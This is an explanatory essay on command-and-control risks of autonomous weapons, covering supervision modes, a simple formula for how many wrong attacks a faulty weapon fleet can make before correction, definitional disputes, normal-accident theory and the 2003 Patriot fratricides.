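# Command and Control Risks of Autonomous Cyber and Kinetic Weapons, and the Case for Trial Deployments

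## What a commander hands over to an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Some are kinetic, meaning they use physical force, as missiles, armed drones and landmines do. Others are cyber weapons, which are software that attacks computers and networks. Militaries are interested in autonomous weapons partly because they can react faster than people and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link to their operators.

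Command and control is the authority and the means by which a commander directs forces, learns what they are doing and changes their orders. Soldiers help by reporting what they see, asking when an order does not fit the situation, and usually stopping when told to. An autonomous weapon has its programming, its sensors and sometimes a communications link. People are still responsible for what it does. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report from June 2026, the US military targeting doctrine revised that April holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use. Commanders who activate an autonomous weapon therefore answer for attacks they did not individually choose and may learn about only afterwards.

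### One attack from start to finish

Military planners often divide an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and call the sequence a kill chain. In an attack on an enemy air-defence radar, the steps involve roughly these decisions:

| Step | What someone has to settle | What a machine can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Does anything in this area look like an enemy radar? | Gathering signals and flagging likely targets |
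| Fix | What exactly is it, and where? | Matching the signal to known types and computing a position |
| Track | Is it still there, or has it moved? | Following it from moment to moment |
| Target | Should we attack this one, with what, and at what risk to people nearby? | Ranking targets, or applying preset criteria with no further approval |
| Engage | Do we fire now? | Launching, or diving onto the target |
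| Assess | Did the attack work, and what else did it hit? | Comparing sensor data from before and after |

A military can automate any of these steps and leave the others to people, and the choice of steps matters a good deal. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that a machine that tracks a target a person has already identified raises far fewer worries than one that finds the target and then passes it to a person to follow. In the second case, the person starts from the machine's classification of the object and may never judge it independently. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American drone that dives into its target and explodes, were relatively cautious in this respect. Operators largely piloted the drone themselves and had to give up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s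 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The step called "target" matters most for command because it includes judging whether destroying this radar is worth the danger to anyone nearby, which cannot be read from a sensor. People who use an autonomous weapon still make this kind of judgement, but they make it in advance and in general terms, by writing the criteria a target must meet and choosing where and for how long the weapon will search.

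### Who can stop the machine

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts machines by what their operators can do while they run.

- In semi-autonomous operation the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval before it continues. People often call this having a human "in the loop".
- In supervised autonomous operation the machine carries on unless a person steps in to halt it, with the human "on the loop".
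- In fully autonomous operation nobody can observe the machine and intervene in time, and the human is "out of the loop".

Scharre illustrates the difference with a household thermostat. It is fully autonomous when the owner is away and can't check whether it worked until returning. If the owner can watch and adjust it from a phone, it is supervised. The mode depends on the situation as well as the machine, so an armed drone that loses its radio link can go from supervised to fully autonomous without a software change, if its program lets it keep attacking. Supervision also comes in degrees. Scharre writes that being able to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic gives only an illusion of control, particularly to someone who is not paying attention.

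A weapon's autonomy doesn't depend on how sophisticated it is. A landmine is a simple device, but it is fully autonomous because it explodes when something presses on it, and nobody approves the explosion or can call it off. Anduril's Altius drones are far more sophisticated. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another in swarms, and the company has marketed them as needing only a supervisor. Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on each attack, which makes the Altius semi-autonomous in practice.

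Such a drone is semi-autonomous partly because of procedure, which a military can change much faster than it can build a new drone. According to NDTV, the revised American doctrine describes an expected shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from semi-autonomous to supervised operation. The document adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

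### Two ways to attack a radar

Scharre compares two existing weapons that could use the same kind of seeker to home in on radar signals. The high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. Its seeker has a narrow field of view and it has little ability to search, so the crew must launch it at a known or likely radar to use it effectively. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles over an area until it detects a target and then dives into it. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need to know only the general area where enemy radars are likely to be.

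The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy one radar, and neither waits for approval after launch. But Scharre classes the HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as fully autonomous, because their crews decide different things before launch. A HARM crew picks a particular radar, and can consider whether it is in a city and how close civilians are. A Harpy crew decides only whether attacking radars across the area is acceptable in general. If the enemy sets up a radar beside a hospital an hour after launch, that radar meets the Harpy's criteria, even though the crew had no chance to consider it.

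The difference is one of degree. Scharre's classification assumes that the crew uses the HARM properly. If they fire it towards a radar that is only likely to be there, they leave some of the target selection to the missile's seeker, but the HARM's short flight and narrow view keep that share small.

A commander would hand over more to a reusable drone than to a Harpy. Because a Harpy cannot come back, launching one is a decision to use lethal force, even if nobody knows which radar it will hit. Scharre imagines a fully autonomous radar-hunting drone that carries several missiles and returns to base. A military could send it on patrol before any fighting had begun, handing over the choice of targets and potentially the decision to start hostilities.

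### Prediction and correction

Because operators often cannot watch an autonomous system in real time, Scharre holds that effective control over it has two components. First, operators must be able to predict accurately how the system will behave in the environment where they use it, including its limits and the conditions under which it will fail, so that they use it only where it will perform properly. Second, they must be able to take corrective action when the system departs from what they intended.

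A commander has to predict both how the weapon will behave and what will happen around it. A landmine works predictably, but the person who lays it cannot foresee who will step on it a year later, and by then has no way to correct it. A HARM crew's prediction has to hold for a few minutes over a small area, while a Harpy crew's has to hold for hours over a wide area where vehicles, civilians and friendly units keep moving.

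Operators also correct failures in different ways. The crew of either weapon can stop firing more of them once one goes wrong, but Harpy operators may have no way to recall those already in the air. The operator of a semi-autonomous drone has the most opportunity to intervene, because they can refuse each shot before it is fired. Scharre warns that even then people may notice a failure only after it has happened, so their presence limits the harm but doesn't prevent it. He calls the harm that a failing system can do before it is corrected its damage potential.

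*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes much writing on loss of control for never saying what control is, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a commander needs all three to correct a weapon. A commander who sees a drone heading for the wrong convoy but cannot reach the drone by radio can sense and decide but not intervene. If the radio works but the picture arrives ten minutes late, sensing has failed, and the ability to send an order is of little use.

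### What counts as losing control

Loss of control means that a weapon no longer behaves as its operators intend. The cause may be a software fault, an operator's misunderstanding, or an enemy who has hacked or deceived the weapon. Militaries most want to avoid what American policy calls an unintended engagement, an attack that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The policy's definition, which Scharre quotes, also covers collateral damage beyond the limits set by the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when, where and against whom troops may use force.

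Operators have control of a weapon when it does what they intend, so a terrible result does not by itself show that anyone lost control. Suppose that a HARM destroys the radar its crew aimed at and the blast kills a family next door. If the crew had weighed that danger and the law permitted the attack, the deaths are regrettable, but the weapon did what its operators intended. A commander who deliberately sends a weapon against a crowded market commits a crime but has not lost control of the weapon. Better software or a faster radio link would not help in either case. Choosing other targets or tactics might have spared the family, and the market attack is a matter for military discipline and the courts.

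A commander can lose control of an autonomous weapon even when it acts lawfully. In a crisis, an autonomous drone might destroy an enemy radar, a legitimate target, when its commander wanted no shooting at all. Scharre counts this kind of unintended escalation among the main dangers.

Chin and colleagues stress that control is relative to a particular person or group and exists at different levels. When an enemy takes over a drone by hacking it, control passes from its owners to the enemy. An army can also lose control of one drone while keeping control of the battle, which is why the number of weapons that fail together matters so much.

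Scharre sets legal and moral questions aside and assumes that the weapon can do its basic task lawfully under most conditions, though he acknowledges that this is open to dispute. Where the assumption is false, the problem begins with the decision to use the weapon at all.

### Software that selects targets

The same analysis applies to cyber weapons, with a computer network as the area of search. The criterion might be that a machine runs a particular version of a program, and the attack exploits a flaw in that program. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard notes that an autonomous agent may be pure software or be built into a robot, and that code governs its behaviour either way.

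Machines could already do much of this work a decade ago. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which computer systems had to find and repair flaws in their own code within seconds, a job that usually takes months, while looking for weaknesses in their opponents' code. Researchers had also developed ways to automatically find bugs and generate working attacks on them. Vignard wrote that automated defences already responded to network threats too fast for people to observe or control in real time. Those defences were fully autonomous in the terms above.

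A response that strikes back at the attacker's computers is more serious. Edward Snowden alleged that MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme, could eventually include this capability, and warned that an error in it could start a war by accident. More generally, Lundgren and Wood argue that some cyber attacks are hard to control once they have begun.

### Why the definitions are in dispute

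Most governments and campaign groups start from a definition close to the one in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 update, annotated by Scharre, 2023, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the predominant view and observes that it covers ordinary equipment that has existed for decades.

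How much the US definition of an autonomous weapon covers depends on the word "select". In the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, the researcher Heather Roff asks whether "select" means anything more than "detect". The answer affects whether the definition covers the HARM, an anti-radiation missile. *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reads the definition as excluding fire-and-forget weapons, and even loitering munitions that wait to strike a target a person has already designated. Lundgren and Wood, however, say it covers anti-radiation missiles, along with other old weapons such as missile interceptors and landmines.

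Some authors and governments have therefore defined autonomous weapons more narrowly. British doctrine once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let the government declare that it had no autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, that it may also be able to change the rules it follows, and that it must exert kinetic force. The last condition excludes cyber weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that militaries could not adequately test a weapon that rewrites its own program, so its use would be illegal and the definition would settle the debate in favour of a ban. That seems right for weapons that rewrite their rules, but Taddeo and Blanchard make that ability optional. The change of internal state that they do require occurs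 in any program that updates a target's position.

Lundgren and Wood prefer to keep a broad base definition and add details for each purpose: which functions the machine performs, against what, and with how much autonomy. They also add the words "if properly functioning". Without them, a rule for weapons that *can* select and engage targets might, read strictly, stop applying to one that has broken down, which is when a commander most needs the rule. In 2026, a UN expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that adds a condition about loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this definition is still too broad, since even a weapon built to attack only equipment can kill people when debris from its targets falls on inhabited areas.

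The most practical gap for commanders may be in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons. The American directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is no longer clear that a person selected what they hit, and the directive does not specify how tightly bounded a target group has to be.

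## How much damage a faulty weapon can do before it is stopped

Scharre divides the risk of a weapon failing into the probability that it fails and the damage that follows. The damage continues until someone corrects the weapon or it stops by itself, for instance because it runs out of missiles.

The damage depends partly on how hazardous the task is, which varies with what the weapon carries, what it attacks and where. A weapon armed with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. Surroundings matter for weapons as they do for self-driving cars, which can do much less harm on a closed track than in a crowded street. But any weapon is inherently more hazardous than most machines. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that a machine that kills when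 it works correctly is much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions.

The damage a faulty weapon can do also depends on how long operators take to correct the failure. They can step in between attacks if the weapon is semi-autonomous, but only after the mission if it is fully autonomous. If the weapon is supervised, slow communications can delay them, and they may then need time to work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it.

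How much damage a weapon can do during that delay depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Scharre compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of weapons with a small drone armed with a pistol. Both could be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage. A military also has to consider how many weapons of the same type it is using at once, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them.

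### A simplified formula

Scharre describes these factors in words. The simplified formula below shows how most of them combine. A "wrong attack" is an unintended engagement.

*Wrong attacks per weapon* are at most the smaller of:
- the ammunition it carries
- its attack rate × the correction delay

*Total wrong attacks* are at most the wrong attacks per weapon × the number of weapons that share the fault.

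Suppose a bad software update makes 100 identical drones mistake ambulances for missile launchers. Each drone carries four missiles and can attack once every two minutes, and the operators need ten minutes to notice the problem and stop the drones. Each drone has time for five attacks but only four missiles, so the 100 drones can make at most 400 wrong attacks.

If faster operators cut the delay from ten minutes to eight, the total stays the same, because each drone still has time to fire all its missiles. With a delay of four minutes, each drone fires two and the total falls to 200. If the military then buys drones that can attack once a minute, the total goes back up to 400.

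Now suppose a person has to approve each attack. If all the operators recognise the ambulances and refuse, there are no wrong attacks. If the pictures are too poor for that, and operators discover the mistake only by seeing what the missile hit, each drone makes at most one wrong attack, so the total is at most 100. It could be much lower if the drones attack at different times and the first operator to notice warns the others. Scharre compares a person in this role to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. Because each attack needs its own approval, one failure doesn't lead directly to many. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which is called automation bias. If operators approve whatever the drones propose, the total is 400 again.

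The formula counts attacks but doesn't include how many people each one kills. It also holds only if the weapon always finds something to attack by mistake, and a faulty drone over empty ocean might find nothing. The number of objects within reach that the weapon would mistake for targets is therefore a third limit on the damage. A weapon can also do harm without attacking anything. Scharre, crediting the researcher John Borrie, compares an armed machine that no longer responds to commands to a mad guard dog. Troops would have to keep clear of wherever it might go.

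A cyber weapon may never run out of ammunition, and if it spreads itself, the number of copies also grows.

### Four weapons that hunt radars

Scharre applies this reasoning to the HARM missile, the Harpy loitering munition and two hypothetical drones. All four could use the same seeker, so all four could mistake a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar.

| Weapon | What people decide | Where and how long it can search | Likely wrong attacks before people can step in |
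|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | To fire at a known or likely radar | A narrow field of view, for about four and a half minutes | One |
| Harpy | To attack radars in a general area | A wide area, for more than two and a half hours | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | To approve each radar the drone finds | A wide area, but each missile it fires has a narrow one | One |
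| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | To send it out | Potentially thousands of miles, for 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Scharre concludes that a Harpy has more damage potential than a HARM, even if their warheads are the same size, but by the formula each can make only one wrong attack. The chance that a weapon will come across something it mistakes for a radar increases with time and area, and a Harpy can search for more than thirty times as long as a HARM can fly. The worst-case damage increases only when operators launch several. If they launch 20 Harpies and the first one hits a civilian radar, they may be unable to recall the other 19.

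The semi-autonomous drone would circle over a wide area like a Harpy. When it found a radar, it would send the details to a distant controller, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings. Scharre says this would need relatively little bandwidth. If the controller approved, the drone would fire a missile much like a HARM at that one radar. The drone could therefore search almost as freely as a fully autonomous one, but if its targeting was faulty, it would probably fire only one missile before the controller could respond. It would need a working communications link to operate this way.

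The fully autonomous drone could keep attacking the wrong objects until it ran out of missiles. It is also the only one of the four that could in effect start hostilities on its own. A commander can send it on patrol without having decided to use force, and it will fire if it detects a radar signal that matches a stored description. If that happens before any fighting has started, the drone fires the first shot at a time and place no commander chose.

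Scharre accepts that countries may decide not to send armed and activated drones on patrol in peacetime, but he finds it entirely plausible that they would in a crisis, because the drones put no crew at risk, can react quickly and can defend themselves if the enemy jams their communications. The formula counts an incident involving such a drone as a single attack, which badly understates its severity.

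People can handle this situation because they can follow vague instructions. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre gave the example of telling troops that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. He was unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences the same way. A military could instead lock the drone's missiles until a commander releases them, but this requires a communications link, and a main reason for wanting full autonomy is that the drone can work without one.

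### The same fault in every copy

In 2007, a software error hit all eight F-22 fighter jets on a flight across the international date line. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), they lost navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. Scharre notes that the date line was foreseeable, but testing had not revealed how the software would respond to it. The jets had pilots, and the error disabled equipment but did not cause an attack. A comparable error in software that selects targets could make every weapon in a group attack the wrong objects at once.

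Weapons can also acquire a shared fault after they enter service. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes how a recognition system loses accuracy when the world stops resembling its training data. This can happen when the surroundings change during a war or when an army changes its uniforms. Every drone with the same recognition system then loses accuracy at the same time. An enemy who finds a way to hack or deceive one drone can probably do the same to the rest.

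People make mistakes too, but Scharre argues that their mistakes vary from person to person. Two soldiers in the same situation may reach different conclusions, and thousands of soldiers along a front are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake. This variety protects an army against mass error, but one person's mistake can still kill many people.

The protection is weaker when people depend on the same information. A false intelligence report or a bad map can lead many crews to attack the same wrong building, though one crew may still see children in the yard and call to check. A semi-autonomous weapon keeps some of this protection because different people review the suggestions of identical software, but automation bias, the tendency to accept such suggestions without enough scrutiny, removes it.

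### Fewer mistakes against larger ones

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, argues, however, that machines may make fewer mistakes than people. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the think tank CNAS, he cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets led to about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces, and that people made most of those misidentifications. He also cites the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 civilians. Simultaneous threats from aircraft and gunboats had overloaded its commanders, and Work thinks better automation for combining the data might have prevented the attack.

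The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) also expected that autonomous weapons could reduce accidental attacks and civilian casualties if militaries designed, tested and used them properly. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that there is a very strong argument for this, because people kill many civilians through war crimes, accidents and imprecise weapons. He said AI could do better, just as self-driving cars should eventually save lives on the road, but that this depends on whether a military is trying to spare civilians.

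The Afghan figure shows that human error is a serious problem, but not whether machines would do better. People presumably made most of the identifications in Afghanistan, so they would probably have made most of the misidentifications too, however skilled they were. A fair comparison would need the error rate of machines on the same scenes, which CNAS does not give. Work also argues that weapons with autonomous functions have been safe and reliable in combat for eight decades. But one of his examples, the Patriot air-defence system, shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. He also says the United States deliberately restricted what its autonomous weapons could attack and how long and how widely they could search, so their record is better evidence for restricted weapons than for autonomous weapons in general.

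Scharre warns that a low failure rate can be misleading. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces in each encounter might seem safe, but over two million encounters it would attack them about 200 times. Human crews with the same failure rate would also make about 200 mistakes, so the total isn't a reason to prefer people. The argument for people has to rest on whether mistakes happen one at a time or all at once.

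Suppose that in a hypothetical campaign of 10,000 attacks, human crews get 1 attack in 100 wrong, for a total of 100 wrong attacks. Machines normally get 1 in 1,000 wrong, for a total of 10, which is 90 fewer. But the machines might share a fault, in which case the 100 drones from the earlier example would add 400 wrong attacks before anyone stopped them. The machines therefore do better on average if the chance of a shared fault during the campaign is below 22.5% (90 divided by 400). With 1,000 identical drones, the fault would add 4,000 wrong attacks, so its chance would have to be below 2.25%.

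The worst case may matter as well as the average. If the chance of the shared fault is 5% and there are 100 drones, the machines average 30 wrong attacks per campaign, compared with 100 for the human crews. But with the machines, about one campaign in 20 would include 400 wrong attacks within ten minutes. An army can usually keep fighting after 100 scattered mistakes over several months. If 400 missiles hit its own troops in ten minutes, it could lose the battle, and if they hit a neutral country, it could end up in another war. So a commander might reasonably prefer the human crews. Someone who cares only about the number of innocent people killed, and thinks the wider consequences are small, should prefer the machines.

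It is also hard to know which side of the threshold a weapon is on. Scharre recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman, investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later, which suggests that the engineers were closer. If estimates for an autonomous weapon varied that much, they could easily put it on either side of the threshold.

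The case for autonomous weapons is probably strongest in a war already under way, where the military can collect data from the conditions its weapons will face. Scharre said on 80,000 Hours that testing could give a good sense of how a system would perform in a conflict like the one in Ukraine, but that we should expect systems planned in peacetime to be less capable once a war starts. People do relatively better in unfamiliar conditions, particularly if the alternative is many identical machines that nobody can stop quickly.

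### Capping the damage

A military can limit the damage from a fault without knowing what the fault will be. The simplest way is to give each weapon less ammunition. If the drones in the example had one missile each, 100 of them could make only 100 wrong attacks, even if their operators lost contact with them. This works only if the military doesn't compensate by launching 400 single-missile drones together. Launching them in four waves, and checking what each wave hit before sending the next, would keep the limit at 100 wrong attacks.

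A time limit reduces the damage just as faster correction does. If each drone has to stop after four minutes unless an operator renews its permission, it can make only two wrong attacks, for a total of 200. The US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by CNAS, similarly requires a weapon that cannot complete its attacks in the time its commander intended to end them or seek further human input. A time limit in software could fail along with the rest of the system, so a physical limit such as a small fuel tank is more dependable. Short missions also leave less time for civilians or friendly troops to move into the area.

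Limiting the area a weapon can attack reduces the number of things it can hit by mistake. One of Work's examples is the CBU-105, an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 submunitions, each of which selects its own armoured vehicle to attack. They attack within seconds, which leaves no time for anyone to correct them, and Work objects that approving each attack would take 40 operators. He fears that requiring this approval could lead commanders to use less precise unguided weapons, which might kill more civilians. A fault in the CBU-105 could still cause 40 wrong attacks, but if operators used it as intended, all of them would fall within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet where a person had decided to attack.

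In some places a weapon can safely wait much longer. The CAPTOR mine, which the United States fielded in 1979, was anchored to the deep ocean floor, where it listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them. It was fully autonomous, but Work considers the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low. There were no civilian objects underwater, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

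All these limits make an autonomous weapon less useful. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a weapon to hunt missile launchers that hid, fired and moved. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. Tests were successful, but the Pentagon never fielded it, because its leaders worried about unintended engagements, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A smaller search area would have made the weapon safer but worse at finding mobile launchers. According to Work, a data link for contacting an operator could have solved the problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

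Militaries mostly choose these limits themselves for now, but diplomats have discussed international ones. Under *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can make autonomously. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two years to develop an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, though the instrument could still become one.

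The draft's list omits the number of weapons that run the same software, which matters as much in the formula as the number of attacks each one can make. An army could replace 1,000 identical drones with ten types of 100, each with separately written recognition software. A fault in one type would then cause at most 400 wrong attacks instead of 4,000. If each new type were as likely to have a fault as the original, the average number of wrong attacks over many campaigns would stay the same, because ten times as many types could have a fault. But all 1,000 drones would be very unlikely to fail together.

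Variety might make testing less thorough, since the army would have ten programs to test. It also protects less if the developers all trained their software on the same images, or if the drones share what they find. Work expects future weapons to exchange target information and coordinate their strikes after launch. A drone that mistook an ambulance for a missile launcher could then send others to attack it, even if their own software would have recognised the ambulance.

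## Why weapon behaviour is hard to predict and supervise

A weapon can work properly for years and then do something that surprises the people trained to use it. Scharre attributes much of this to brittleness. An automated system does exactly what it is programmed to do, so it is reliable in the conditions its designers planned for, but it can fail badly in others because it lacks common sense. If someone mistakenly sets an alarm clock for 7 p.m. instead of 7 a.m., it will ring at 7 p.m., whereas a person given the same instruction would probably ask about it.

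Failures are harder to explain in an air-defence system than in an alarm clock, because the radars, radio links, software and launchers all affect one another. The system also has several modes, and the same command can prepare it to fire in one mode but make it fire in another, so operators have to remember which mode it is in. If a unit sets up its radars in an untested arrangement, they may interfere with each other and show a target where there is none.

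### Software that learns to recognise targets

Engineers wrote the rules for earlier automated systems, so people could read and override them. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) contrasts these systems with deep learning systems, which derive their decisions from data in ways that people often cannot see.

Suppose a developer trains a program to tell tanks from trucks using thousands of photographs. The program might learn to identify tanks by their turrets, but if most of the tanks were photographed on muddy ground, it might learn to identify them by the mud. Either rule would score well on test photographs from the same collection, so the army might not find out which rule the program uses until it mistakes a truck on muddy ground for a tank.

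Real systems make mistakes of this kind. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and his colleagues tested image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by the outline and saw a cat, while the networks, trained on ordinary photographs, mostly went by the texture.

Recognition software is hard to supervise, even for someone who knows how often it is wrong. People tend to confuse vehicles that look alike, are far away or are half hidden, so an officer can guess when a soldier's report needs checking. But the software can fail on an image that any soldier would find easy, so the operator can't tell from the image when to check the result.

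### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly causes the next and leaves little time for anyone to step in.

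Perrow thought the danger came from combining complexity with tight coupling. A university is complex, but if a lecturer falls ill there is time to find another. A dam is tightly coupled, because a breach floods the valley straight away, but engineers understand fairly well how its parts affect one another. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

Scharre retells the best-known case, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that showed this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened automatically to let out steam and then stuck open. Its indicator light failed, so the operators did not know that the reactor was losing water.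 All this happened in 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

Each of these faults was minor and preventable. The relief valve was itself a safety device. Adding safeguards doesn't always help, partly because each one is another part that can fail.

A weapon becomes more tightly coupled when its software can go from detecting an object to firing at it without a pause. Waiting for a person's approval loosens the coupling, provided the person has time to think and can see what is happening. The operators at Three Mile Island had some 2,000 alarms in their control room and still had to guess what was happening in the reactor.

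Perrow's theory is useful mainly as a guide to where accidents come from. An army can test the radar, the software and the crew separately, find nothing wrong, and still not know what will happen when they work together. Anything that can fail will fail if people use it for long enough, but the theory doesn't predict whether a commander should expect an accident once a century or once a week.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

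The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to find incoming missiles and aircraft, and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles such as the HARM.

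On 24 March, according to Scharre (others give 23 March), a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded radio signal, should have revealed the mistake, but it failed. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, but its operator accepted the software's classification and approved the attack, which killed the Tornado's two-man crew.

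Three safeguards had failed together, which can look almost impossible if each is assumed to fail independently. Suppose the software misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000, IFF fails for one in ten, and operators approve one mistaken attack in ten. If these failures are independent, a battery will shoot down one friendly aircraft in 100,000. But operators who know only what the software shows them have no independent reason to refuse. If they approve every attack, the rate rises to one in 10,000. A single event can also disable several safeguards. At the Fukushima nuclear power station in 2011, the earthquake that cut off the electricity supply also caused the tsunami that flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

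After the loss of the Tornado, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. Scharre describes how a second shootdown happened anyway, on 2 April:

1. A Patriot battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile. Electromagnetic interference had probably created the false track, possibly because the unit had arranged its radars in a non-standard way.
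2. The operator did not know that the track was false, and brought the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an attack.
3. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, so once it was ready it could fire at any active threat. The operator either did not know this or forgot it in the heat of the moment.
4. The battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18C fighter, killing the pilot.

Army investigators could not explain why the missile hit the fighter. It may have locked onto the aircraft because it was nearby, but the Defense Science Board's summary suggests that the software classified the fighter itself as a ballistic missile.

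In the first shootdown, the operator wrongly decided to fire. In the second, according to Scharre, the operator did not mean to fire. Neither crew could easily get a second opinion. The Board found that Patriot units, radar aircraft and warships did not reliably share what they saw, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

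The second shootdown fits Perrow's theory well. Nobody had foreseen how radar interference, a confusing mode and a standby order meant to make the system safer would combine. The first fits less well, because it is hard to call an accident inevitable when it follows from a fault that people knew about and neglected. IFF had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Scharre thinks the operator's excessive trust in the software was preventable too.

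Losing trust in the Patriot also had a military downside. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre writes that after the second shootdown the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion.

### How rare errors add up

Suppose a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking a friendly aircraft each time it encounters one. Over two million encounters, the chance that it makes no wrong attack is 0.999999 multiplied by itself two million times, or about 0.14. There is therefore an 86% chance of at least one wrong attack, and the average number is two. To bring the chance of any wrong attack down to 5%, the error rate would have to be about one in 39 million, which is far too low to measure in ordinary testing.

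This assumes that errors are independent. If they come from a shared fault, the same average could result from many campaigns with no errors and a few very bad ones.

The example is close to what happened in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over or near some 60 Patriot batteries. (The U.S. Army's 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, gives the number as 54 batteries.) The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If we assume two million observations, two shootdowns make an error rate of one in a million.

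The record looks much worse when measured per engagement. The Patriots fired on 11 occasions, nine times at Iraqi missiles and twice at friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side. Army investigators called this rate unacceptable. Both figures are correct, as is a third, of about one aircraft lost for every 20,500 sorties, which a pilot needs when deciding whether it is safe to fly. An operator deciding whether to trust the software when it recommends firing needs the 18%.

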